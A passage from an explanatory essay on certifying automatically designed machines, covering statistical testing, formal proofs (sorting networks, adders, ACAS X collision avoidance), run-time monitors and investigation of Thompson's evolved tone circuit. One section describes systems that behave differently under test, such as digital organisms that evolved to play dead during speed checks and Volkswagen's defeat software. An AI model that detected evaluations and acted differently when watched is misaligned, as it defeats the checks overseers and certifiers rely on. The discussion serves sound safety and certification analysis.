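*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes an assessor who isn't sure that the tests are independent. At first, his confidence grows almost as fast as that of assessors who assume independence. It then peaks, and further successful tests lower it, eventually towards zero, probably because a very long run of successes begins to suggest that the tests are repeating one another.

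According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), clean tests cannot undermine the assessor's confidence if he gives some probability to the machine having no faults. The paper's example is a nuclear protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70 per cent sure that it has none. A manufacturer who can't justify any such probability for an unexplained machine will therefore get less from a long test.

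### Machines that behave differently under test

A machine may also respond to the test itself. In another story that Lehman and colleagues collected, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they appeared dead during the test and reproduced quickly afterwards.

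When Ofria made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, the organisms evolved to do the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking how fast each family line copied itself in the main environment. Nobody had programmed the organisms to deceive, but the test removed those that were fast during it and left those that were fast only outside it.

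Volkswagen's engineers did something similar on purpose. American regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory while the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software to detect this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, it checked the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

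Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between emissions in tests and on the road without looking at any software. A research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid them to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving, partly because it expected American diesels to be a good example for Europe. They put portable instruments in three cars and drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within it, which suggested that the instruments were working. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

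The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update that helped very little. In September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve the 2016 models without an adequate explanation, the company admitted what it had done. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Road measurements were enough to show that the approvals were unsound, but regulators had to threaten to withhold approval to find out why.

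An automated design system could produce a milder version of the same fault without a dishonest engineer. If its objective is to minimize the emissions measured over the official sequence of speeds, that objective doesn't cover emissions at any other speed. The car would then run cleaner in the test than on the road, even though its software doesn't detect the test.

Unannounced tests in service help with both problems. The tester measures machines that customers are already using, during normal work, so there are no special test conditions for a machine to detect or for a search to have exploited. The European Union added road tests to its approval of new cars in 2017. It now also requires member states to check cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 registered in the previous year.

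The rule of three helps decide how many such checks to make. If a machine misbehaves in at least 1 per cent of its working hours, a random sample of 300 hours has at least a 95 per cent chance of including an hour when it misbehaves. The Volkswagens misbehaved so often that one long drive was enough to reveal the problem. Random checks will almost never find a failure that happens once in a billion hours, and any fault they do find is already in machines that customers are using.

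### Whether checking is easier than producing

People who are comfortable with unexplained machines often say that a design's origin doesn't matter, because checking a design is easier than producing one. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the general idea in December 2022. One of his examples was shopping, where most people can tell which of two smartphones is better but hardly any could build one.

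John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, disputed the idea the same month in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks it comes from computer science, which has a class of problems, called NP, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. But problems belong to this class because their solutions are easy to check, so the class can't show that checking is easy in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anybody can do this, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

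One reply is that customers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can ask the programmer for a program and a proof that it stops, and checking a proof is usually easy. I find this convincing but limited, because the producer must then supply a proof as well, and an evolutionary search produces only a layout and a score.

Wentworth had argued about shopping earlier that year with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. His example was the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows indoor air out of the window and so draws warm air into the house through gaps elsewhere. Wentworth thought many buyers never noticed because the air in front of the machine feels cold. Christiano thought he was exaggerating how much cooling was lost. Either way, a buyer has to know about the leak before he thinks of measuring the temperature in the next room. The official American rating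 now allows for the leak, so buyers can benefit from a check they would not have invented.

Whether an unexplained machine is easier to check than to design depends on the requirement. A long search produced Zhou and colleagues' combiner, and one short simulation could check it, so checking was far easier. But if the same sort of search took a weekend to design a flight controller that must not fail catastrophically more than once in a billion hours, checking that requirement by testing would take 340,000 years.

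Showing that a machine is bad is also much easier than showing that it is good. A single drive up the Pacific coast discredited the Volkswagens, but no number of drives could have shown that a car's software contained no other way to cheat. A certifier who has only tests can reject many bad designs with little effort, but to approve a good one for a demanding job, he needs the manufacturer to supply something easier to check than everything the machine will ever do.

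## Proving or enforcing safety without understanding the design

A mathematical proof can cover every input a machine might receive, even when there are too many to test. This works even for a design that nobody understands, because engineers can prove that a machine gives the right answer without knowing why its parts are arranged as they are. When they can't find a proof, they can sometimes add a simpler device that takes over before the unexplained machine does harm.

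### An evolved sorting network

A sorting network puts numbers in order through a fixed series of steps. Each step compares the numbers on two set wires and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Designers want as few steps as possible. For 16 numbers, Bose and Nelson needed 65 steps in 1962 and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others reduced this to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and Green found a network with 60 later that year.

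In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used an evolutionary search to design sorting networks. His program kept a population of 65,536 networks and scored each one by how many test lists it sorted correctly. The best result had 65 steps. He then let the test lists evolve too, scoring them by how often nearby networks failed to sort them, so any common but faulty design soon faced tests that exposed its faults. This search found a network with 61 steps. The search had some human help, because every network in the first generation began with the same 32 steps as most of the best known designs.

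A sorting network with 16 inputs can receive 16 different numbers in 16! orders, or about 21 trillion. A certifier needs to check only the 65,536 possible strings of 16 zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of them will sort any list of 16 numbers, a theorem called the zero-one principle.

To see why, suppose a network fails on some list of numbers, so that a larger number comes before a smaller one in its output, say 9 before 4. If we replace every number up to 4 in the original list with a 0 and every larger number with a 1, then run the network again, each step that compares a 0 with a 1 does what it did with the original numbers, and swapping two equal digits makes no difference. The zeros and ones therefore come out where the numbers they replaced did, with a 1 before a 0. So any network that fails on some list also fails on some string of zeros and ones, and there are only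 2^16 of those strings to try.

A laptop can try them all in less than a second. If the network passes, the certifier knows that the design sorts any 16 numbers, but not what the fortieth step is for. He could delete each step in turn and repeat the check, which would take about 4 million trials. That would show which steps are necessary, but not what they contribute. Batcher's 63-step network from 1964 does have an operating principle. It sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves by a rule that works for any power of two, so an engineer who understands it can build a network for 32 numbers. The evolved network has two fewer steps but doesn't show how to build a larger one.

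### Comparing an adder with a simpler adder

An adder for 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test. Engineers instead use equivalence checking, where they prove that a new circuit always gives the same output as a simple reference circuit. For an adder, the reference can be a slow circuit that adds one digit at a time, carrying when needed.

The checking program connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds logic that outputs a 1 whenever their answers differ. A solver looks for an input that produces a 1. It reasons about the logic to rule out enormous groups of inputs at once, often by first proving that certain points inside the two circuits always agree. If no input can produce a 1, the circuits are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver gives the engineer an input that demonstrates the fault.

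At the chip company Nvidia, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022), in *PrefixRL*, trained a program by trial and error to design adders. Its circuits took up as much as 16 per cent less area than existing designs for 32-bit numbers, and 30.2 per cent less for 64-bit numbers, at the same speed. The slow part of addition is working out the carries. Any block of digits either generates a carry itself (g) or passes on a carry that arrives from the right (p). For a left block 1 and a right block 0, the combined block has

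g = g₁ or (p₁ and g₀), and p = p₁ and p₀.

This rule gives the same result however the blocks are grouped, just as ordinary addition gives the same sum wherever the brackets go. The grouping affects only the size and speed of the circuit. Roy and colleagues restricted their program to legal groupings, so every design it could produce was a correct adder before anybody checked it. It is unexplained why a particular grouping makes a smaller circuit, but a certifier doesn't need to know.

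Nvidia reported in 2022 that its Hopper graphics processors contained nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed by AI. In 2024 Lai and colleagues reported adders up to 26 per cent faster and up to 30 per cent smaller than PrefixRL's. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and an automatic score to select which to keep. In 2025 the company announced that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's chips. The chip's designers required verification that the shortened circuit still computed the same function.

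### A multiplication procedure that algebra can check

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49.

The procedure forms 48 products. Each one multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the second's, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 products. Number the entries of each matrix from 1 to 16, and call the three sets of weights u, v and w. The procedure is correct if

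Σ u_r(i)·v_r(j)·w_r(k) = T(i, j, k)

for every i, j and k, where the sum runs over the 48 products. T is 1 if entry i of the first matrix times entry j of the second belongs in entry k of the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. This gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. A short program can check them exactly, and together they cover every pair of matrices there could be. Nobody has to know why 48 products are enough.

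The equations are also stricter than a casual description of the task. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a method that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, but it relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. His method therefore can't be used on a large matrix divided into blocks, where a saving would be most useful. AlphaEvolve's procedure never reverses the order of a product, so it can be used on blocks. A certifier who required only "4 by 4 matrices, 48 multiplications" could not have distinguished the two methods.

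### Collision advice from an optimised table

ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision, shows how much proof can contribute even though keeping aircraft apart lacks the short, complete specification that sorting and arithmetic have.

All large airliners carry an older system, TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Experts wrote its many rules by hand. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller. Under its rules, TCAS could not reverse its advice when that advice was failing.

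Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe a replacement whose rules nobody writes. The designers supply a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, and a list of costs. A near collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, costs a great deal. Each piece of advice to the pilot, or advisory, costs a little, and reversing one costs more. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. The expected cost J of being in situation s is

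J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·J(s′)],

where a is an advisory (or silence), c is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that the next situation will be s′.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 1. If staying silent leaves a 2 per cent chance of a collision, its expected penalty is 20. If advising "climb" leaves a 0.05 per cent chance, its expected penalty is 1.5, including the 1 for the advisory, so the computer enters "climb" in the table for that situation. The actual calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Once a second during flight, the system estimates where both aircraft are and looks up what to do.

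Parts of the table surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the best action is sometimes to wait. Kochenderfer and colleagues explained that waiting shows which aircraft will end up higher and avoids advice that the system would have to reverse. Engineers can therefore explain individual features of the table and know how it was calculated, but nobody has a reason for each of its millions of entries.

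The team tested the table on more than 100,000 encounters recorded by radar and on simulated encounters, some of them deliberately difficult. Over six rounds, experts reviewed the results and asked for changes. ACAS X reduced near collisions to 4.8 per cent of the number expected with no system, compared with 9 per cent for TCAS, and issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. On approaches to parallel runways, however, it issued 10,363 advisories, compared with 7,580 for TCAS, because the designers hadn't included such approaches in the model.

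### What the proof found

The table was too large to prove anything about directly, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, proved results about the motion of aircraft instead. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision. They then compared these regions with the table.

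Their model assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, and that the pilot responds within a set time and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of gravity or more. Take an aircraft with vertical speed v whose pilot is told to climb at speed u. Once it has reached that speed, t seconds after the pilot responds, it has gained at least

u·t − (u − v)²/(2a),

where a is the acceleration. If the aircraft starts level and has to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, this comes to 25t − 39 feet. It therefore needs about 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet above another aircraft at its own height. If the two are closing at 800 feet per second, "climb" is safe only when they start more than about 4,950 feet apart. A pilot who flies level for five seconds before responding needs another 4,000 feet.

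Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that under these assumptions an aircraft will never have a near collision if it receives only advisories from the safe regions. They wrote each region in two equivalent forms, one easier to use in the proof and one that a computer could quickly compare with the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same theorem as a test case for transferring a safety proof from one form of a model to another.

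The table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of position, speed and previous advisory. If the pilot delays three seconds, its advice was either safe or could not be improved on at 97.7 per cent of these points. At the remaining 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, the table gave an advisory outside its safe region even though a provably safe one was available.

The true share of counterexamples in the table may be higher than 2.3 per cent. A longer account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports similar numbers of counterexamples, but also reports that this check covered only the roughly 196 billion points where no advisory was already in force. Fifteen billion counterexamples would be nearly 8 per cent of those points.

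In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that is 600 feet higher, 4,000 feet ahead and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither pilot acted, the aircraft would pass about 560 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot of the climbing aircraft levels off at once and no further advice follows, the vertical gap will be about 30 feet.

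Many of the counterexamples were less alarming because the first analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later. When the researchers allowed for one later correction, the 15 billion counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how they assumed pilots would respond. These were more serious, since no later advice in the model was guaranteed to prevent a near collision. In one, two aircraft are descending 1,500 feet apart and closing slowly, and the advisory in the table is to keep descending. A near collision follows whatever advisory comes next, although an initial advisory to climb would have prevented it.

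The developers used counterexamples to create difficult test encounters. They traced one bad "do not climb" instruction mainly to how the table estimated horizontal timing, which they began to improve. Their own simulations had independently found the fault that brought the two aircraft within 30 feet. That agreement between the proof and the simulations is reassuring, but it also means the discovery can't be credited to the proof alone.

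Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. It covered only the points stored in the table, but real aircraft are nearly always between those points, where the system interpolates each advisory's score. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between, "climb" and "descend" score 5 each, so "level off" wins with 6, although it wins at neither stored point. Checking the two points would not show whether levelling off was safe.

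The analysis also left out sensor errors, encounters with several aircraft, and adjustments that ACAS X makes for nearby ground. In the model, the other aircraft could not turn or change speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removed that restriction by treating the encounter as a game in which each aircraft makes its own decisions.

### From the table to the cockpit

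The standard for ACAS X equipment, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2018), is 1,366 pages long. The FAA's approval standard took effect in February 2020. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets global rules, accepted the version for large airliners as an alternative to TCAS from November 2022. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) reports that simulations showed about 20 per cent fewer near collisions than with the current TCAS. The 2012 simulations had shown a reduction of nearly half, and the difference is a reason to be careful with early figures for any optimised design.

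Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a set of slides for an FAA workshop, that no manufacturer had applied for approval of the new system under the 2020 standard. A revision of the standard was under review, and European rules still did not allow the system. EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* proposes to allow it.

The slides also explain why regulators could be fairly lenient about a table that nobody can read. The FAA classes missing or incorrect advice as hazardous, but allows it to happen more often than other failures of that severity, because pilots also look out of the window and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. The agency describes TCAS as a supplement to the pilot, who remains responsible for avoiding collisions. A machine that flew the aircraft by itself would be harder to get approved.

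### The neural-network version

The table for drones, ACAS Xu, was too large for the computers meant to hold it. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it, and these needed only a few megabytes. But unlike the table, the networks had no list of stored answers that a checker could go through.

The networks consist mostly of units that output their input if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Once you fix which units are on and which are off, a network becomes a set of linear equations, which a computer handles easily. But each network has 300 units, so there are 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that considers both states of a unit only when it has to. They used it to prove, for example, that a network will not raise an alert about an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone.

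In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 properties verified by this line of work. Each property concerns a single decision, but a series of decisions that each look reasonable can result in a collision. Genin and colleagues list this cumulative effect among the main obstacles to verifying a neural-network system, and ask whether anyone can verify the safety of such a system even in principle.

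Newer verification tools can handle much larger networks than Reluplex could. The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark in an annual competition for these tools. Leading programs such as α,β-CROWN first calculate rough limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs, then divide the range only where the limits are too loose. For the larger networks, though, researchers typically prove only that small changes to a particular input, such as a photograph, won't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't show that a drone using the network will avoid collisions.

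### Where a proof stops

Every proof in this section is about a diagram, a table of numbers or a set of equations. To certify a physical machine, somebody also has to show that it matches that description.

Engineers routinely prove properties of ordinary digital chips from their logic diagrams. The manufacturer guarantees that the transistors will behave like the logic on the diagram, provided the design follows certain timing rules. An evolved circuit may break those rules. When engineers drew the audio-tone circuit as a logic diagram and simulated it, the simulation did not work, so a proof based on the diagram would not have applied to the real circuit. A search that uses only guaranteed parts in permitted ways, as PrefixRL did, gives up some freedom, but a proof can apply to the design it produces.

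Even software can differ from its model. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that a verifier could certify a neural network as safe for a range of inputs even though the network misclassified some of them when it ran on a real computer. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic caused the errors. AlphaEvolve's 4,096 equations have a similar limit because they are exact, while most computers store only a fixed number of digits.

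A proof also covers only what is in the specification. An adder that passes an equivalence check may still overheat. A collision-avoidance system could satisfy "no near collisions" by ordering a climb whenever another aircraft appeared on the horizon, but pilots would soon switch it off. Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions do not address unnecessary alerts, so the developers still needed simulations for those.

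Checking can also take a lot of computing time. For a sorting network, the time doubles with every wire added, so at a billion strings a second, checking a network with 64 wires would take nearly 600 years. The ACAS X comparison took 480 processor cores about eight days. Halving the grid spacing in all six measured quantities would multiply the work by about 64, and the same cores would need almost a year and a half. The difficulty of equivalence checking depends on a circuit's structure as well as its size, and multipliers are much harder to check than adders. A manufacturer who intends to rely on a proof should therefore choose a kind of design that the tools can handle before starting the search.

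### A simple machine in charge of a complicated one

If engineers cannot prove that an unexplained machine is safe, it may be enough to prove that a simpler backup is. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, in which a complex controller runs the equipment most of the time, backed up by a simple controller that engineers understand and have verified. A run-time monitor switches control to the backup before the equipment reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe. In 2001 Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

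The monitor's rule can be very short. Suppose an unexplained controller flies a drone near a fence that the drone must not cross. The drone is d metres from the fence and approaching at speed v. The backup can brake at rate b, after a delay of τ for the monitor to check and switch. The unexplained controller may stay in charge as long as

v·τ + v²/(2b) < d.

At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 30 metres, so the backup has to take over at that distance. The formula doesn't depend on the controller, so it is equally valid for an evolved circuit, a neural network or a person with a joystick.

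ASTM International, an American standards body, adopted this approach in its standard F3269, first published for drones in 2017 and extended to aircraft in general in 2021. The standard describes how a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions can keep an aircraft within safe limits even if it contains a function too complex to assure in the usual way. Engineers then focus their strictest work on those three parts. American F-16 fighters have a similar, well-tested system, in which the pilot takes the place of the complex function. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, a computer rolls it upright and pulls up. The system has saved more than ten pilots since 2014, some of whom had passed out.

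Jeannin and colleagues suggested using their safe regions in the same way. Before ACAS X issued advice to the pilot, a monitor would compare that advice with the safe region and substitute a safe advisory if necessary. The monitor would need to check only the current situation, and it would work equally well between the stored points of the table. But it would add another component to the aircraft, and its guarantee would still fail if the other aircraft did something the model excluded.

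### What a monitor needs

A monitor works only if it can detect the danger, has enough time to act, and can switch to something safe. These conditions are hard to meet for the hospital's unexplained pump controller, which gives noradrenaline to raise blood pressure.

The monitor can measure the patient's blood pressure but not the blood supply to his fingers, so the most it can do to protect them is limit the dose. It also needs its own pressure sensor, because a faulty one shared with the controller would give both the same wrong reading.

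The drug takes about half a minute to act, so a monitor that waits until the pressure is dangerously low will intervene too late. It has to act on where the pressure is heading. But if it intervenes too early, it will keep interrupting a controller that was working well, and the hospital will mostly be using the backup. The manufacturer should therefore record every intervention. It should also penalise interventions during the search, or the search may produce a controller that relies on them.

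Switching off the pump could make the patient's blood pressure collapse. A safer fallback is the readable one-line controller described earlier, with its setting K halved. Even a patient twice as sensitive to the drug could then tolerate a delay of about 79 seconds, well above the 45 seconds of the wider tubing. The backup will correct low pressure more slowly, but a doctor can verify that it works with both kinds of tubing. This would give the hospital reasonable protection against a dependency it might never have discovered.

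A monitor of this kind could not protect an aircraft from the failure of an unexplained bracket that holds an engine to the wing. A design search might have given the bracket a strange, light shape that passes every strength test, and a crack might be growing where no inspector would think to look. The bracket would break in a fraction of a second, and the monitor would have nothing to switch to. The manufacturer could add a conventional bracket strong enough to hold the engine alone, but it would add more weight than the new bracket had saved.

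## Investigating how the machine works

No proof covers the engine bracket, and no monitor could replace it in flight. To approve it, a certifier needs someone to find out how it works, or at least what it depends on. Investigators have tried this with a few products of automated design. They rarely explained everything, but a partial explanation was sometimes enough to settle a safety question.

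### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes an evolutionary search that scored every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Configuring each cell took 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

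The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, outputting a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the wave, but Thompson supplied neither. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, while the waves take 0.1 or 1 millisecond to complete a cycle, at least tens of thousands of times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

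The search began with 50 random strings. To score one, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and compared the average output voltage for each tone. A bigger difference earned a higher score. The best circuit survived unchanged, and the other 49 places went to offspring with an average of 2.7 mutations each. At five seconds per circuit, testing 5,000 generations takes about two weeks, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

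In earlier attempts, he had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those searches failed because small improvements did not raise the score. With the new score, the best circuit in generation 220 just copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the best circuit was producing waveforms that a digital designer would find absurd. The chip's makers had designed its transistors to be fully on or fully off, but the score did not require that. The last stray spikes disappeared from the output at around generation 4,100.

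Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. He eliminated about half of the circuit by tracing the wires back from the output. Next, a program picked cells at random and clamped them, fixing each cell's output at a constant 0 or 1. If the circuit still worked as well as before, the clamp stayed on. In the end, 32 cells remained unclamped.

Some of those 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of them badly damaged the circuit's behaviour, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Deleting the unconnected cells to simplify the design would have broken the circuit.

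The automatic clamping program also wrongly clamped a few cells. Each had too small an effect for the program to detect, so it clamped them one after another until the combined damage was obvious. Thompson had to sort these out himself, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. If a manufacturer reports that twenty features of a design don't matter, the certifier should ask whether anyone tested the design with all twenty removed at once.

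### What the circuit depended on

During the search, the chip's case was at 31 °C, give or take five degrees. The finished circuit worked perfectly over that ten-degree range. To test it outside that range, Thompson put a 60-watt light bulb near the chip, and on a cool evening he opened the laboratory windows.

At 31 °C the output was steady at 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and steady at 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin around both tones. These thresholds rose with temperature. At 43 °C the upper threshold had risen past the higher tone, so the output occasionally dropped to 0 volts when it should have stayed at 5. At 23.5 °C the lower threshold had fallen past the lower tone, so the output occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit could still tell high frequencies from low ones at both temperatures, but with shifted thresholds.

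Retellings tend to exaggerate how sensitive the tone circuit was to its surroundings. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab", which a reader could easily take to mean a single temperature. Nobody could sell a circuit that limited, but one that works from 26 to 36 °C might be acceptable in a heated cabinet. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) lists humidity and nearby FM radio stations among the conditions that early evolved circuits came to need, but Thompson's paper describes no test of either on the tone circuit.

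Thompson also loaded the design onto a different region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region. When he continued the search there, it recovered perfect performance within 100 generations. This is encouraging for an engineer who can rerun the search, but it doesn't help a customer who has already bought the first design.

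### Taking the circuit apart

The chip was hard to investigate because, as Layzell (1998) explains in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, test equipment cannot reach the individual elements of an FPGA. He built a board of accessible components partly to avoid this problem. He contrasts the tone circuit with an earlier oscillator from the same laboratory, which had evolved in a simulator. Its cells switched in about a nanosecond, yet it oscillated at only 4 kHz. Its behaviour could be calculated, and analysis of the simulation showed that two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency were drifting in and out of step. Oscillations at 100 MHz and 100.004 MHz, for example, do this 4,000 times a second.

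In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an investigation of the tone circuit. They started from the 32 cells and fed in abnormal signals. When they gradually raised the frequency from 1 to 10 kHz, the output flicked between low and high rather than passing through intermediate voltages, and it spent more time high as the frequency rose. This suggested that some of the circuit behaved like ordinary logic after all, so they drew it as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C.

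The diagram contained loops, in which a cell's output eventually affects its own input. The behavior of such loops can't be predicted from logic alone. But whenever the input was high, the gates in parts A and B broke all of their loops, and both parts settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds and stayed there until the input went low again. Part C, a loop that holds the output steady, also did not change during this time.

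The investigators then sent single pulses instead of a continuous tone. The output was high after a 50-microsecond pulse and low after a 500-microsecond pulse. The output reached its new value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The circuit was therefore responding to the length of the pulse, although it had apparently been inactive while the pulse lasted.

They found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity:

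- They measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during a pulse.
- They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour they wanted to observe, but they managed to watch at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked. None of these signals was active during a pulse.
- They built a small detector out of two other cells, to catch flickers too short to show up outside the chip. It caught none.

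The researchers next simulated the circuit with many combinations of delays and stray capacitances, but the simulation never told the tones apart. They also rebuilt the circuit from separate chips with similar relative delays, and that version failed too. In both attempts, the circuit settled quickly and then stayed still, which matched the earlier measurements. The failures showed that the logic diagram left out something essential that existed only in the original kind of chip.

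The investigators found their best clue in the history of the search, when they went back to the first circuit that had responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, this ancestor's output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input it didn't use.

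With this clue the investigators could explain most of the finished circuit. Part A starts to oscillate when a pulse ends, and how it starts depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C convert the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady output, which works only if the signals from A arrive with the right delays. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of those signals. Varying the delays in a simulation of B and C had an effect similar to interfering with the cells.

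They could explain how the circuit read its timer, but they never found the timer itself or learned why A starts differently after a long pulse. They ruled out hidden activity, heat from the chip itself and metastability (a state in which a logic element hovers between 0 and 1). They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

### Long-term behaviour without a full explanation

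The investigators still couldn't explain the tone circuit's timing, but they concluded that the circuit was highly unlikely to misbehave in the long term, which is useful to a certifier. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour purely because of their internal dynamics. A search that tests each candidate for five seconds cannot detect this. In the tone circuit, every high half-cycle of the input returns the logic to the same state. With a 1 kHz tone, this resets the loops a thousand times a second, so disturbances can't build up in them over hours or months.

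A weak point in their argument is that whatever registers the length of a pulse could in principle also carry something over from earlier pulses, since it must survive the reset for parts B and C to read it. The single-pulse tests are evidence against this, because one long pulse was enough to switch the output after several short ones. The reset also doesn't protect against ageing or cold weather, so a certifier would still need separate evidence on those.

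### Finding hidden dependencies

The tone circuit's temperature range and the region of silicon where it worked best had both stayed the same, or nearly the same, throughout the search. An investigator can therefore begin by listing everything that didn't vary. For a search on real hardware, this includes the specimen, the room, the power supply and the length of each test. For one in a simulator, it includes the simulator's assumptions and omissions.

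The investigation should also cover the measuring instrument. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, describes a search for circuits that oscillate at a chosen frequency. The resulting circuits ran at a multiple of that frequency, but the scoring system registered it as the correct one. A similar error makes a fast wheel appear to turn slowly on film. A second instrument sampling at a different rate would have revealed the error.

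Designs scored at a fixed set of frequencies invite the same trouble. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that designs gravitational-wave detectors, with a simulator that checks each design at 100 frequencies between 20 and 5,000 Hz:

f_k = 20 × 250^((k − 1)/99), for k from 1 to 100.

Each frequency is about 5.7 per cent above the one before, so near 1,000 Hz the simulated frequencies are about 57 Hz apart. A detector could perform well at every checked frequency and badly between them. A certifier can test for this by having somebody simulate the finished design at frequencies halfway between the original ones.

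The list of constant conditions may be long, but an investigator can change many of them at once. If the machine still works after 32 conditions are changed, that one test removes most of the suspicion that it depends on any of them. If it fails and a single change is responsible, the investigator can restore half of the conditions, test again, and keep halving the remaining candidates. Five more tests will identify the condition. The method can go wrong if two changes cancel each other out or cause a failure only in combination, so it is worth repeating with the conditions grouped differently.

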